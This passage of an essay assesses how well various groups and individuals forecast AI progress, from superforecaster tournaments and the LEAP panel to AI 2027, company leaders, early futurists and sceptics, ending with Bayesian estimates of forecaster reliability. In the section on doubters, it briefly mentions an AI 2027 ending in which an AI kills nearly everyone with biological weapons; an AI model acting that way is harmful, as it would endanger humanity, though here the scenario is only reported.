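Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. The typical ratio between the columns on a single question favours the specialists by a little under 3 to 1. That is a fairer measure of how much better they did than multiplying all four ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 but assumes the questions were independent. The same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

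The specialists' lead may also come from a general optimism about technology, since people who expect every technology to advance quickly will look accurate about whichever ones do. On climate technology, where progress was slow, specialists did worse than superforecasters. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. This is only a hint, because these were different specialists from the ones who answered about AI.

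Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual members of both groups did no better than two very simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both methods. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but not enough to beat extending the trend.

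Accurate and inaccurate participants gave similar estimates of the risks facing humanity by 2100, including the risk from AI. The organisers therefore could not use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run views to trust, as they had hoped to do. The next large set of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%.

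Metaculus offers some evidence that AI is harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. Forecasters did better than a formula based only on how often similar things had happened before, but their lead was smaller on the AI questions (0.88 points) than on all questions (1.25 points). The gap may exist only because the site asks harder questions about AI.

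### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel, LEAP, has asked new questions roughly once a month since June 2025. According to *Introducing LEAP*, it began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, plus 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The four groups of experts gave much the same forecasts, so economists were not noticeably more sceptical than people who work at AI companies.

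Several of the panel's forecasts were out of date almost at once. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems, so 33% meant solving five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them, though no more than one each. The jump in ability was therefore smaller than the jump in the score. But Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems, too many for luck with one or two to explain why the forecast was wrong.

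The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the end of the year: 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

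These forecasts almost exactly match the old trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours in late April becomes 3.4 hours by the end of December. Doubling every four months, as METR's more recent data suggested, would make it 6.4 hours. The panelists may not have made this calculation, but they forecast as if the faster progress since 2024 would not last. Their longer-range forecasts were even more cautious. The median expert gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, although the seven-month trend, starting from Mythos, would reach it early in 2027.

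The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. A 10% forecast gets a log score of −2.30 if the event happens. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81% for 2040 and another quarter gave 30% or less, so some individuals will score much better than the median.

The panel's survey asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events had most resembled a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into weeks. The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), originally reported the average expert's answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress by 2030, and this became one of the panel's most quoted results. A reader noticed that it didn't match the question, and the blogger titotal explained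 the problem in detail.

The share of the panel expected to choose rapid progress can differ greatly from the probability that it happens. For example, an expert might give rapid progress a 10% chance, and expect 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. She would then expect a share of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 22%, more than twice the chance she gives to the event. The institute corrected the wording. It can still score the answers in 2030 as forecasts of a vote, but some panelists probably misread the question too, and nobody can tell from the 23% how likely the experts thought rapid progress was.

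### Forecasters who were close

People who followed AI closely, and mostly expected a lot from it, did much better on one set of questions. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its readers and followers to forecast what would happen by the end of 2025, and 421 took part. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, so they were far from a representative sample of researchers.

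The table gives their median forecasts for five benchmarks, alongside the results Epoch AI reports. RE-Bench tests machine-learning research, OSWorld tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and Cybench tests hacking. The last column shows the pace multiplier, calculated on the log-odds scale for every test except RE-Bench, where scores can go above 1.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Pace multiplier |
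|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.37 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.93 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.48 |

The geometric mean of the multipliers is 1.07, so AI moved about 7% faster than these forecasters expected. That is very close, but it averages large misses in opposite directions. Epoch AI read some forecasters' explanations. On Cybench, many relied on a feeling that the test was hard instead of extending the trend. Many also thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected scores to rise quickly to the top because companies train their models with that test in mind.

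The forecasters did worse on events outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an old starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. But they overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

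The FrontierMath result suggests that the progress in mathematics was foreseeable. The AI Digest group's forecast of 40% for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. Todd, who forecast in August 2025 with several more months of evidence, expected 32% by the end of *2026*, and even that was higher than most of the LEAP panel expected. This doesn't show that enthusiasts are better forecasters in general, because within the AI Digest group, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

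### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* predicted much faster progress than any of the surveys. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was moving at about 65% of the pace in its scenario, but that figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the scenario's 15 numerical predictions for 2025 were about computing power, so the project averaged within each category first to keep them from dominating the result. Counting every prediction equally would have made the forecast look better, at 75% or 84%.

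The scenario's largest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where it forecast that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 and the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than forecast, while its revenue was $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The forecasters now think they overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, and that the speedup at the end of 2025 was roughly at the scenario's starting level.

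The forecast for time horizons is harder to grade because the project published a graph with an error in one curve. AI was progressing at 0.66 times the pace of the printed curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of the curve that the project's model should have produced. Grading the forecast as published requires the first number, but the second is better evidence of whether the model was any good.

Most of the scenario's descriptions held up. It predicted that in 2025 coding agents would start to change programmers' work while consumer agents struggled to find users, and the project reasonably marks both predictions correct. The scenario overestimated the leading American company's lead, putting it at three to nine months, while the project puts the real lead at two months or less.

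By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace, according to Lifland and colleagues, two of whom helped write *AI 2027*. Revenue was well ahead of the scenario, which had the largest company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic at around $65 billion. The scenario, which many readers dismissed as science fiction, was too fast on most measures but closer than the LEAP medians, which AI passed within weeks or months.

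### What company leaders said

The heads of AI companies made the boldest claims. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions. By August it had graded five of them, four as misses and one, gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, as a hit. The site collects what it calls the "loudest" predictions, which probably makes the record look worse than a full list would. The four misses also differ a good deal from one another.

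- Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI would increasingly likely surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Systems that beat experts at some tasks still failed at work that competent people do, so this was wrong on any ordinary reading.
- Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. It wasn't. By October 2026 AI was writing most of Google's production code, so Amodei was right that a large change was coming but much too early.
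- Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year. The ledger marks this as missed, but the word "may" makes it nearly unscorable, and the AI Futures Project's account of coding agents in 2025 would justify at least a partial success.
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who worked at Google at the time, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten.

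Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, on the conservative site Townhall, that Hinton now admits the mistake. Bolt treats it as a sign that AI makes workers more productive without replacing them. Hinton's advice was certainly bad, since hospitals still need radiologists. But his underlying prediction was about reading scans, and the ledger lists the claim under "Radiologists obsolete", which is about jobs. The number of working radiologists can't show whether a program reads scans better than they do.

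Most of the larger claims by AI leaders can't be checked yet. In January 2025 Amodei predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. His prediction is close to the forecast that AI will be smarter than humans at most tasks, and it comes due at the end of 2027. Altman expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in August 2025 that AGI might come in five to ten years. *Introducing LEAP* quotes Musk as putting the chance that AI exceeds all humans combined by 2030 at "~100%". A forecast of exactly 100% gets a log score of minus infinity if it turns out to be wrong.

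Other people's forecasts with specific dates were sometimes too optimistic about AI progress and sometimes too pessimistic. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, Aidan McLau gives a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but an OpenAI system solved one about nine months after the deadline, so McLau was much closer than the researchers who said 2054. The collection also credits the AI critic Gary Marcus with correctly predicting that no system would manage more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of 2025. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast rapid progress in mathematics. Marcus dismissed this as "pure fantasy", but it was one of the few forecasts that turned out to be right.

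### Who was closest?

In October 2026 Todd compared all these groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months. He concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated progress, with superforecasters and the public furthest off and AI experts somewhat closer, but that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

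Todd also reports his own mistakes. In March 2025 he gave rough figures for the end of 2026, and he judges about three to be on track and three or four too slow. In his formal forecasts for LEAP, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. He expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, less than half of what AI scored a year earlier. He did better on the 80% time horizon, forecasting six hours when most people said three. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematical problem by the end of 2027, which earns a log score of −2.66, slightly worse than the median LEAP expert's.

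He gives two main reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he put many forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may have been too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP or employment by now, and he judges that they were right.

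The errors depended on the kind of question as well as on who answered it.

| Kind of question | Too slow | About right | Too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving open mathematical problems | Researchers, LEAP, Todd | | McLau, by nine months |
| Mathematics tests | 2022 tournament, LEAP, Todd | AI Digest | |
| Programming tests | LEAP on LiveCodeBench Pro | | AI Digest and *AI 2027* on SWE-bench Verified |
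| Hacking tests | AI Digest | | |
| Folding laundry, Angry Birds | | | Researchers in 2016 |
| AI companies' revenue | AI Digest, superforecasters, *AI 2027* for 2026 | *AI 2027* for 2025 | Perhaps Todd |
| Public concern | | | AI Digest |
| AI as good as people in general | | | Musk |

People most often underestimated AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which are also the easiest to train models on. They tended to expect AI to handle the physical world, and the public to react, sooner than either happened. Revenue doesn't fit this pattern, since it depends on customers but still grew faster than almost anyone forecast.

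Todd's ranking of the groups is less secure than his finding that most forecasts were too slow. He compares medians with results instead of applying a scoring rule to everyone's probabilities, so a forecaster whose median was slightly off gets little credit for having given a wide range. The groups also answered different questions at different times. His claim that superforecasters did worst fits the 2022 tournament, but on time horizons in 2026 they were slightly closer than the experts. He also judges company leaders by a rule of thumb, not a list of their claims. Including Musk's and Amodei's failed predictions about 2025 would make the leaders look considerably worse.

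Scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon also all rose because the same models improved. Todd's examples therefore amount to one large surprise, that the fast trend of 2024 continued and then sped up. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same comparison would have ranked the superforecasters near the top and the company leaders at the bottom.

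## Do the early forecasters deserve credit?

Most of the early forecasters will have their forecast of human-level AI tested only once, decades after they made it, whereas someone who forecasts a benchmark score can try again next year. Simon, Good and Minsky all died without seeing human-level AI.

The table rates the main early forecasts on direction, date and route as of December 2026. "Supported" means that AI already outperforms professionals at some of the relevant tasks and is still improving, though it trails them at others. "Unsettled" means that the forecaster predicted something much larger, such as superintelligence, which AI's results so far can't confirm or rule out.

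| Forecast | Direction | Date | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: imitation game | Right | Missed (2000) | Far too little storage |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion | Right | Missed by 30 years | Roughly right for chess |
| Simon, 1960: any work a man can do | Supported for desk work | Missed (1980) | Wrong: hand-written programs |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine | Unsettled | Missed (2000) | Largely right: a very large neural network |
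| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" | Supported | Missed (1997 at the latest) | None given |
| Moravec, 1988: robots with human intelligence | Supported for the intelligence, less for the robots | Open (2038) | Largely right: more computing power |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence | Supported | Open (2030) | Too broad to be wrong |
| Bostrom, 1998: superintelligence | Unsettled | Open (2033) | Doubtful: copying the brain's principles |
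| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005: human-level intelligence | Supported | Open (2029) | Largely right: more computing power |
| Yudkowsky's institute, early 2000s: its own AI passes human level | Supported, but others built the AI | Missed (2020) | Wrong: a small project with clever algorithms |
| Yudkowsky, 2008: one AI rapidly outgrows everything else | Unsettled | None given | Mostly wrong so far |
| Legg, 2011: human-level intelligence | Supported | Open (50% by 2028) | None given |

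Simon's timing was the furthest off. He gave machines twenty years to learn any work a man can do, and 46 years after that deadline they still can't do all of it. Good's deadline passed 26 years ago, but he was much closer on how AI would be built. He proposed a very large neural network 47 years before deep learning took off, and apart from the miniature radio transmitters, his proposal is a fair description of today's leading models. Most AI researchers of the time were writing rules by hand, so the method was harder to predict than the fact that AI would become more capable.

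Almost all the forecasts from 1988 onwards are still open. Legg's is the easiest to score because he gave probabilities. Spreading them evenly between his dates gives about a 42% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2026. If it hasn't arrived by then, his log score is ln 0.58, or −0.54. An imaginary sceptic who in 2011 gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2100, also spread evenly, would score −0.02. The sceptic would be ahead, but would have given that outcome only 1.7 times the probability Legg did. If human-level AI arrived in 2027, Legg would be ahead, having given that outcome about 36 times the probability the sceptic did.

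### What audits of futurists found

A forecaster's record on other predictions is some evidence of how far to trust the one about AI. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu went through Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded the predictions that were old and precise enough to check, taking each exactly as written. Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Most of the others couldn't be graded because their predictions were too vague or too far ahead.

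Kurzweil's admirers cite a much higher figure. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu got his 7% by grading the list Diamandis had cited.

Luu thinks Kurzweil went wrong mainly by expecting accelerating growth almost everywhere. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that human lifespans were increasing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years the increase would be more than a year every year. The real increase was about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and Luu saw no acceleration in the data.

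Holden Karnofsky reached a more favorable verdict the same year in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had Arb Research, a small research firm, collect predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and left out the fiction that had made them famous. The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead.

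| Writer | Right, leaving out ambiguous cases | Right, counting ambiguous cases as failures | Right among difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 35% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 47% | 40% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 32% | 28% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive and Heinlein's bad, and thinks that even offhand guesses by novelists were far from hopeless. In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones. He also thought that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two in the air. One of Heinlein's successful predictions was that nobody would invent time travel.

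His conclusion is convenient for him, because he had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history and wanted to know whether such long-range claims should be taken seriously. But he chose the three writers because people call them the "Big Three", and beforehand he had seen only a couple of articles listing examples of their good and bad predictions. Most of the predictions had no clear date, which is a more serious weakness. Arb usually filled in the average from the same writer's dated predictions, so the study is better evidence about direction than about timing.

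Luu and Karnofsky disagree mostly because they studied different people, but they also disagree about Kurzweil. Karnofsky calls his record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", relying on two earlier audits. The first was *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), in which Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade 172 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale. The nine volunteers Armstrong recruited rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group was harsher, with 30% and 57%. For the second audit, in 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and false grades outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

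Luu objects that a "weakly true" prediction is false as written. He also objects to adding up all the volunteers' grades, because the total doesn't show how many predictions came true. In the 2020 audit, 3 of the 105 predictions count as true by average grade, 6 by median grade, and 14 by most common grade.

Strict grading is right for someone deciding whether to rely on Kurzweil's 2029 date, but it is too harsh a test of whether he saw where technology was going, because it treats a prediction that came true three years late the same as one that never will. One reader of Armstrong's first audit noted in 2020 that several of the 2019 predictions about software, such as live captions and translation, had come true only in the previous few years. Kurzweil had done much worse on hardware and biology. Timing is a weakness of his predictions, even though, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s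 Slippery Futurism*, he says he began studying technological change because he saw that technology businesses often fail through bad timing.

Professional forecasters from the 1960s did about as well as Asimov. According to Open Philanthropy, Richard Albright had eight experts grade 100 technology forecasts from Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, and about 45% were accurate. Muehlhauser reads Kahn and Wiener as having been 90–95% confident, which would give them a Brier score of about 0.47, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every forecast a 50% chance. Karnofsky replies that people can be badly overconfident and still have interesting ideas that are often right, which seems true of Simon as well.

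Luu found that the more accurate predictors knew their subject in detail. His main example is Steve Yegge, a programmer who got about half of his predictions about the software industry right. Luu remembered Yegge as accurate before grading him, so this isn't a fair sample. Detailed knowledge also can't be enough to make someone's predictions accurate, because few people in 1960 knew more about AI than Simon did.

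### Which route did AI take?

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about nearly every step toward machine intelligence, so their debate is a good test of who understood how it would develop. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written in 2023, checks their claims one at a time by asking whose readers would have been less surprised by what happened.

Yudkowsky was right to doubt Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts that Hanson thought was promising. He suggested replacing its English words with meaningless symbols to see what it could still do, and expected it to do very little. Today's language models don't use Cyc. He has also been right so far that AI would come before computer copies of human brains.

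Hanson was right that AI designs would converge and that improvements would spread from one project to another. In 2008, Yudkowsky looked at the variety of designs and concluded that it would be very hard to transfer what one AI had learned to another. Since then, nearly everyone has adopted neural networks, mostly of a single type called the transformer. Engineers can sometimes combine two related networks just by averaging their internal numbers.

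Hanson also did better on computing power, which matters more. Yudkowsky thought a mind about as smart as a human's might run even on a 1996 desktop computer. But AlexNet, the image-recognition program usually taken as the start of deep learning, depended on graphics chips that let its creators train a much larger network. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in training doubled about every six months, and most of the progress depended on that growth.

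The review slightly favors Hanson overall but leaves open how much AI needs human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in 2017 without studying any human games, as Yudkowsky would have expected, but language models learn from a large share of everything people have written. Yudkowsky later said he had predicted in the debate that AI with a simple design would work well across many subjects, but the review found no such prediction there.

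Events since 2023 have supported Yudkowsky's view a little. He expected AI to speed up its own development, and METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests that this has begun. But a doubling of the pace is far from one AI pulling far ahead of everything else within weeks. In 2025 the leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, which fits Hanson's view better.

Yudkowsky also argued that a dull person and Einstein are close together on the scale of possible minds. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, recalls people at Yudkowsky's institute expecting AI to pass through the whole human range in days to months. In mathematics, it took about four years. In 2022, critics were pointing out that GPT-3 couldn't reliably work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another, and in 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In office work and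 freelance projects, AI is still within the human range.

Yudkowsky has accepted that he was wrong about how long AI would take to cross the range of human intelligence. His defenders point out that his original argument was mainly about how far intelligence can go beyond Einstein's, which nobody has tested yet. Four years is also very fast compared with most technologies. But people who expected the crossing to take days had no reason to expect a period like the present one, in which AI is better than professionals at some jobs and worse at others.

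### How the doubters did

The early doubters' views have held up well. Dreyfus said that hand-written rules would not scale up from small problems, and they didn't. Shannon suggested that machines might need a new design in which no single component had a simple job, which describes neural networks well. He also said in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off. Both were closer than Simon on how AI would be built, and Shannon was closer on when. Neither ruled out that machines would eventually succeed, so they weren't wrong about that either.

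More recent doubters have done worse. In his open letter, Alexander accuses Pinker of finding it implausible, at every stage since GPT-2 in 2019, that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. By Alexander's account, he predicted in the 2022 debate that larger models would stop failing at problems like the trophy sum, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 got such sums right the next year. In February 2023 Pinker said that AI at the time couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

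Pinker's 2023 remark has no probability, deadline or measure, so anyone scoring it has to supply them. METR's time horizon has grown exponentially since then, and by that measure Pinker was wrong. His log score is −0.92 if "I doubt" meant 60% confidence and −2.30 if it meant 90%. But Alexander chose these statements while arguing against Pinker, and a proper audit would start from everything Pinker has said about AI.

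Pinker's November reply begins with the other side's forecasts. One ending of *AI 2027* has an AI kill nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030, and Pinker notes that 2027, its authors' most likely year, was then about six weeks away. He says his scepticism in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* was about scenarios like this. He may well be right about those, and none of them has reached its forecast date. But the remark about exponential improvement was about what AI can do, and has to be judged separately.

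Brooks is much easier to score because his predictions have dates. He has been right that driverless taxis would spread slowly, but that forecast is about how quickly people adopt a technology. Even a perfect record on taxis would be little evidence of whether machines can outdo people at most intellectual tasks. His lenient "no earlier than" rule also makes his hits less impressive than they look.

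Ed Zitron has the weakest record. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu calls him the most widely cited AI sceptic he has seen. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, read the posts it linked to, and dropped any predictions that nobody could check. He found that the rest were generally wrong, as was the reasoning behind them.

In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in both 2024 and 2025, and Google's and Microsoft's rose by about 15% a year. Zitron also thought Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini app was so absurd that the company's chief executive should lose his job, but the app reached 750 million. His argument that AI had stopped improving depended on the claim that models would never make fewer factual errors than they did in 2024.

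Luu was fair to Zitron in at least one case. A Reddit user had listed Zitron as wrongly predicting that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Zitron had written that it would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu didn't score this prediction, because a company with large losses has to do one or the other. But Luu graded alone, was openly exasperated by the material and expects his article to contain errors. He also chose Zitron for being famous, and the most vocal people on either side aren't necessarily representative.

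He compares Zitron with Kurzweil. Kurzweil kept predicting extremely fast progress and Zitron kept predicting that progress would stop, but both supported their claims with numbers that turn out to be unsound when someone checks them. When their predictions failed, both made new ones of the same kind.

### The case for giving credit

Matthews has written one of the more useful accounts of being wrong. In 2015 he attended a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. He expected to hear about malaria nets and caged hens, and was surprised how much of the talk was about AI. In an article for Vox, he worried that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting people who could be helping the world's poorest. Eleven years later he calls it "extremely obvious" that he was wrong.

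He blames two habits of thought. He had assumed that if AI were going to matter so much, banks, insurers and mainstream computer scientists would already be preparing for it. He now thinks they were worse at prediction than he had believed, or less interested in it. He also distrusted any argument that required much imagination. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were testing them, but not a machine that could outwit a person.

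Matthews credits the people he met with taking seriously the possibility that AI would improve quickly and change society, and with choosing careers accordingly. He doesn't credit them with exact forecasts, since they disagreed among themselves. Two of them were Chris Olah, who helped found the study of what goes on inside neural networks and co-founded Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who shaped the character of its model Claude. But Matthews admits that he doesn't remember everyone he talked to. The people he names are those who became important, and others at the conference may have chosen careers for the same reason and achieved nothing. He also works for a funder that was already interested in AI risk in 2015, so he isn't a neutral judge.

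Matthews's better evidence is that people from the same circles have since been right again. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made very accurate predictions about AI in 2025, though they greatly underestimated how much the companies would earn. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, projected in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. When Matthews wrote, investment in 2026 was on course to reach $650–700 billion.

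Williams gives the forecasters more limited credit. He divides their current view into three claims: that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. He doubts the speed and scale in all three, because extraordinary events are rare and anyone who predicts the largest and fastest change in history needs very good evidence. But he has found no sceptical argument that refutes the claims, so he thinks sceptics must allow that the forecasters might be right. He also thinks being right about the direction matters a great deal by itself.

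The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On being wrong about AI* (2023), is less sure that anyone earned much credit. In a 2009 conversation with Yudkowsky, he said that, for all he knew, human-level AI might be thousands of years away. He regrets that now. But he points out that Yudkowsky expected someone to discover a revolutionary key to intelligence, and didn't foresee that engineers would get so far by making neural networks larger. Kurzweil came closer, but his dates were so precise that Aaronson assumed he couldn't have a sound method. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knows of no principle he should have used to predict what happened.

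He does think he made one avoidable mistake, which was to demand proof from people who predicted dramatic change but not from people who expected things to stay much as they were. "For all I know, thousands of years" sounds humble, but it led him to act as though nothing would happen. Peter Norvig, a leading AI researcher, described a similar problem in a comment under the essay. He distrusts Kurzweil's reasoning but trusts Kurzweil's predictions more than his own, because they have turned out better.

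### Objections to giving credit

Nobody deserves much credit just for imagining a machine smarter than people, because science fiction already had the idea. *2001: A Space Odyssey* showed audiences a thinking computer in 1968, and *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999) followed. But a film isn't a claim that its events will happen, and although millions of people had seen these films by 2015, hardly any changed careers because of them. Good and Legg said how likely they thought such a machine was and when they expected it, which exposed them to being wrong.

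A second objection is that with so many people predicting so many things, some were bound to be right. This is a strong objection to praising anyone for a date, and Matthews mentions the Extropians, a group of futurists whose speculation went badly wrong. It is weaker against Good's guess about a neural network, which was detailed and had several parts. The later successes of people like Cotra also count against luck, though perhaps not very much, because most of them have the same cause, which is that AI improved faster than expected in 2025 and 2026. These forecasters also belong to a younger generation, so their accuracy can't show that Vinge or Kurzweil reasoned well.

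Critics also complain that the predicted dates keep moving. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, an essay from late 2025, notes that Metaculus's date for AGI had slipped from 2030 to 2033 within the year. Every year for about seven years, Elon Musk had promised fully self-driving Teslas within about a year. The essay jokes that if the Metaculus date kept slipping by three years every year, it would reach 2057 by 2033.

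Some slippage is normal. Suppose that in 2025 someone spreads the probability of AGI evenly over the next twenty years, with a median of 2035. If nothing has happened by 2030, the remaining probability covers 2030 to 2045 and the median becomes 2037 or 2038. An honest forecaster's date can therefore slip by half a year every year without any change of mind. A slip of three years in one year is too large to explain this way, so Metaculus forecasters did become more pessimistic about AI progress. Dates have also moved in the other direction. In 2023, the HLMI date in AI Impacts' survey moved 13 years earlier. Moving a deadline mostly damages a forecaster's claim to know when AGI will arrive. The essay itself accepts that AGI will probably come eventually if science keeps advancing.

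The most practically important objection is that someone can be right about what AI will do and wrong about how dangerous it will be. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed in 2008 that machine intelligence would matter enormously. By 2023, according to the review of their debate, Hanson put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1% and Yudkowsky put it above 99%. At least one of them is badly wrong about the danger, though both were right about AI's importance. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also supports this objection, since accurate and inaccurate forecasters gave similar estimates of the risk.

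### How much trust does one hit earn?

Bayes' rule gives a rough answer. Suppose that 10% of the people who make forecasts about AI are reliable, and that reliable forecasters were four times as likely as the others to have said early on that machines would pass humans. Out of 1,000 forecasters, 100 are reliable. If 40% of them made the call, that is 40 people. Only 10% of the other 900 made it, which is 90 people. So 40 of the 130 who made the call are reliable, or about 31%. In odds, the calculation is

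1/9 × 4 = 4/9.

One correct forecast therefore raises the probability that a forecaster is reliable from 10% to 31%, which still leaves them more likely than not to be unreliable. The result depends on the factor of four, which is how much more likely reliable forecasters were than unreliable ones to make the forecast. If they were only twice as likely, the 10% would rise to just 18%. If they were ten times as likely, it would rise to 53%. A second correct forecast with a factor of four would raise the 31% to 64%, but only if it was independent of the first.

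Misses should also lower our estimate of a forecaster's reliability. If Good's route deserves a factor of ten, and reliable forecasters were half as likely as others to miss a date by as much as he did, the combined factor is five, and the probability that he was reliable rises to 36%. Simon might get a factor of two for the direction, but a factor of one half for the date and another for the route. His probability then falls to 5%, which is lower than where he started. These factors are guesses, and they treat the direction as settled, but other reasonable guesses would also leave Good well ahead of Simon.

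Much less of this trust carries over to the same people's claims about danger. Suppose half of those who are reliable about AI's abilities are also reliable about its dangers, compared with 10% of everyone else. The chance that a given forecaster is reliable about danger then rises from 14% before the correct forecast to 22% after it.

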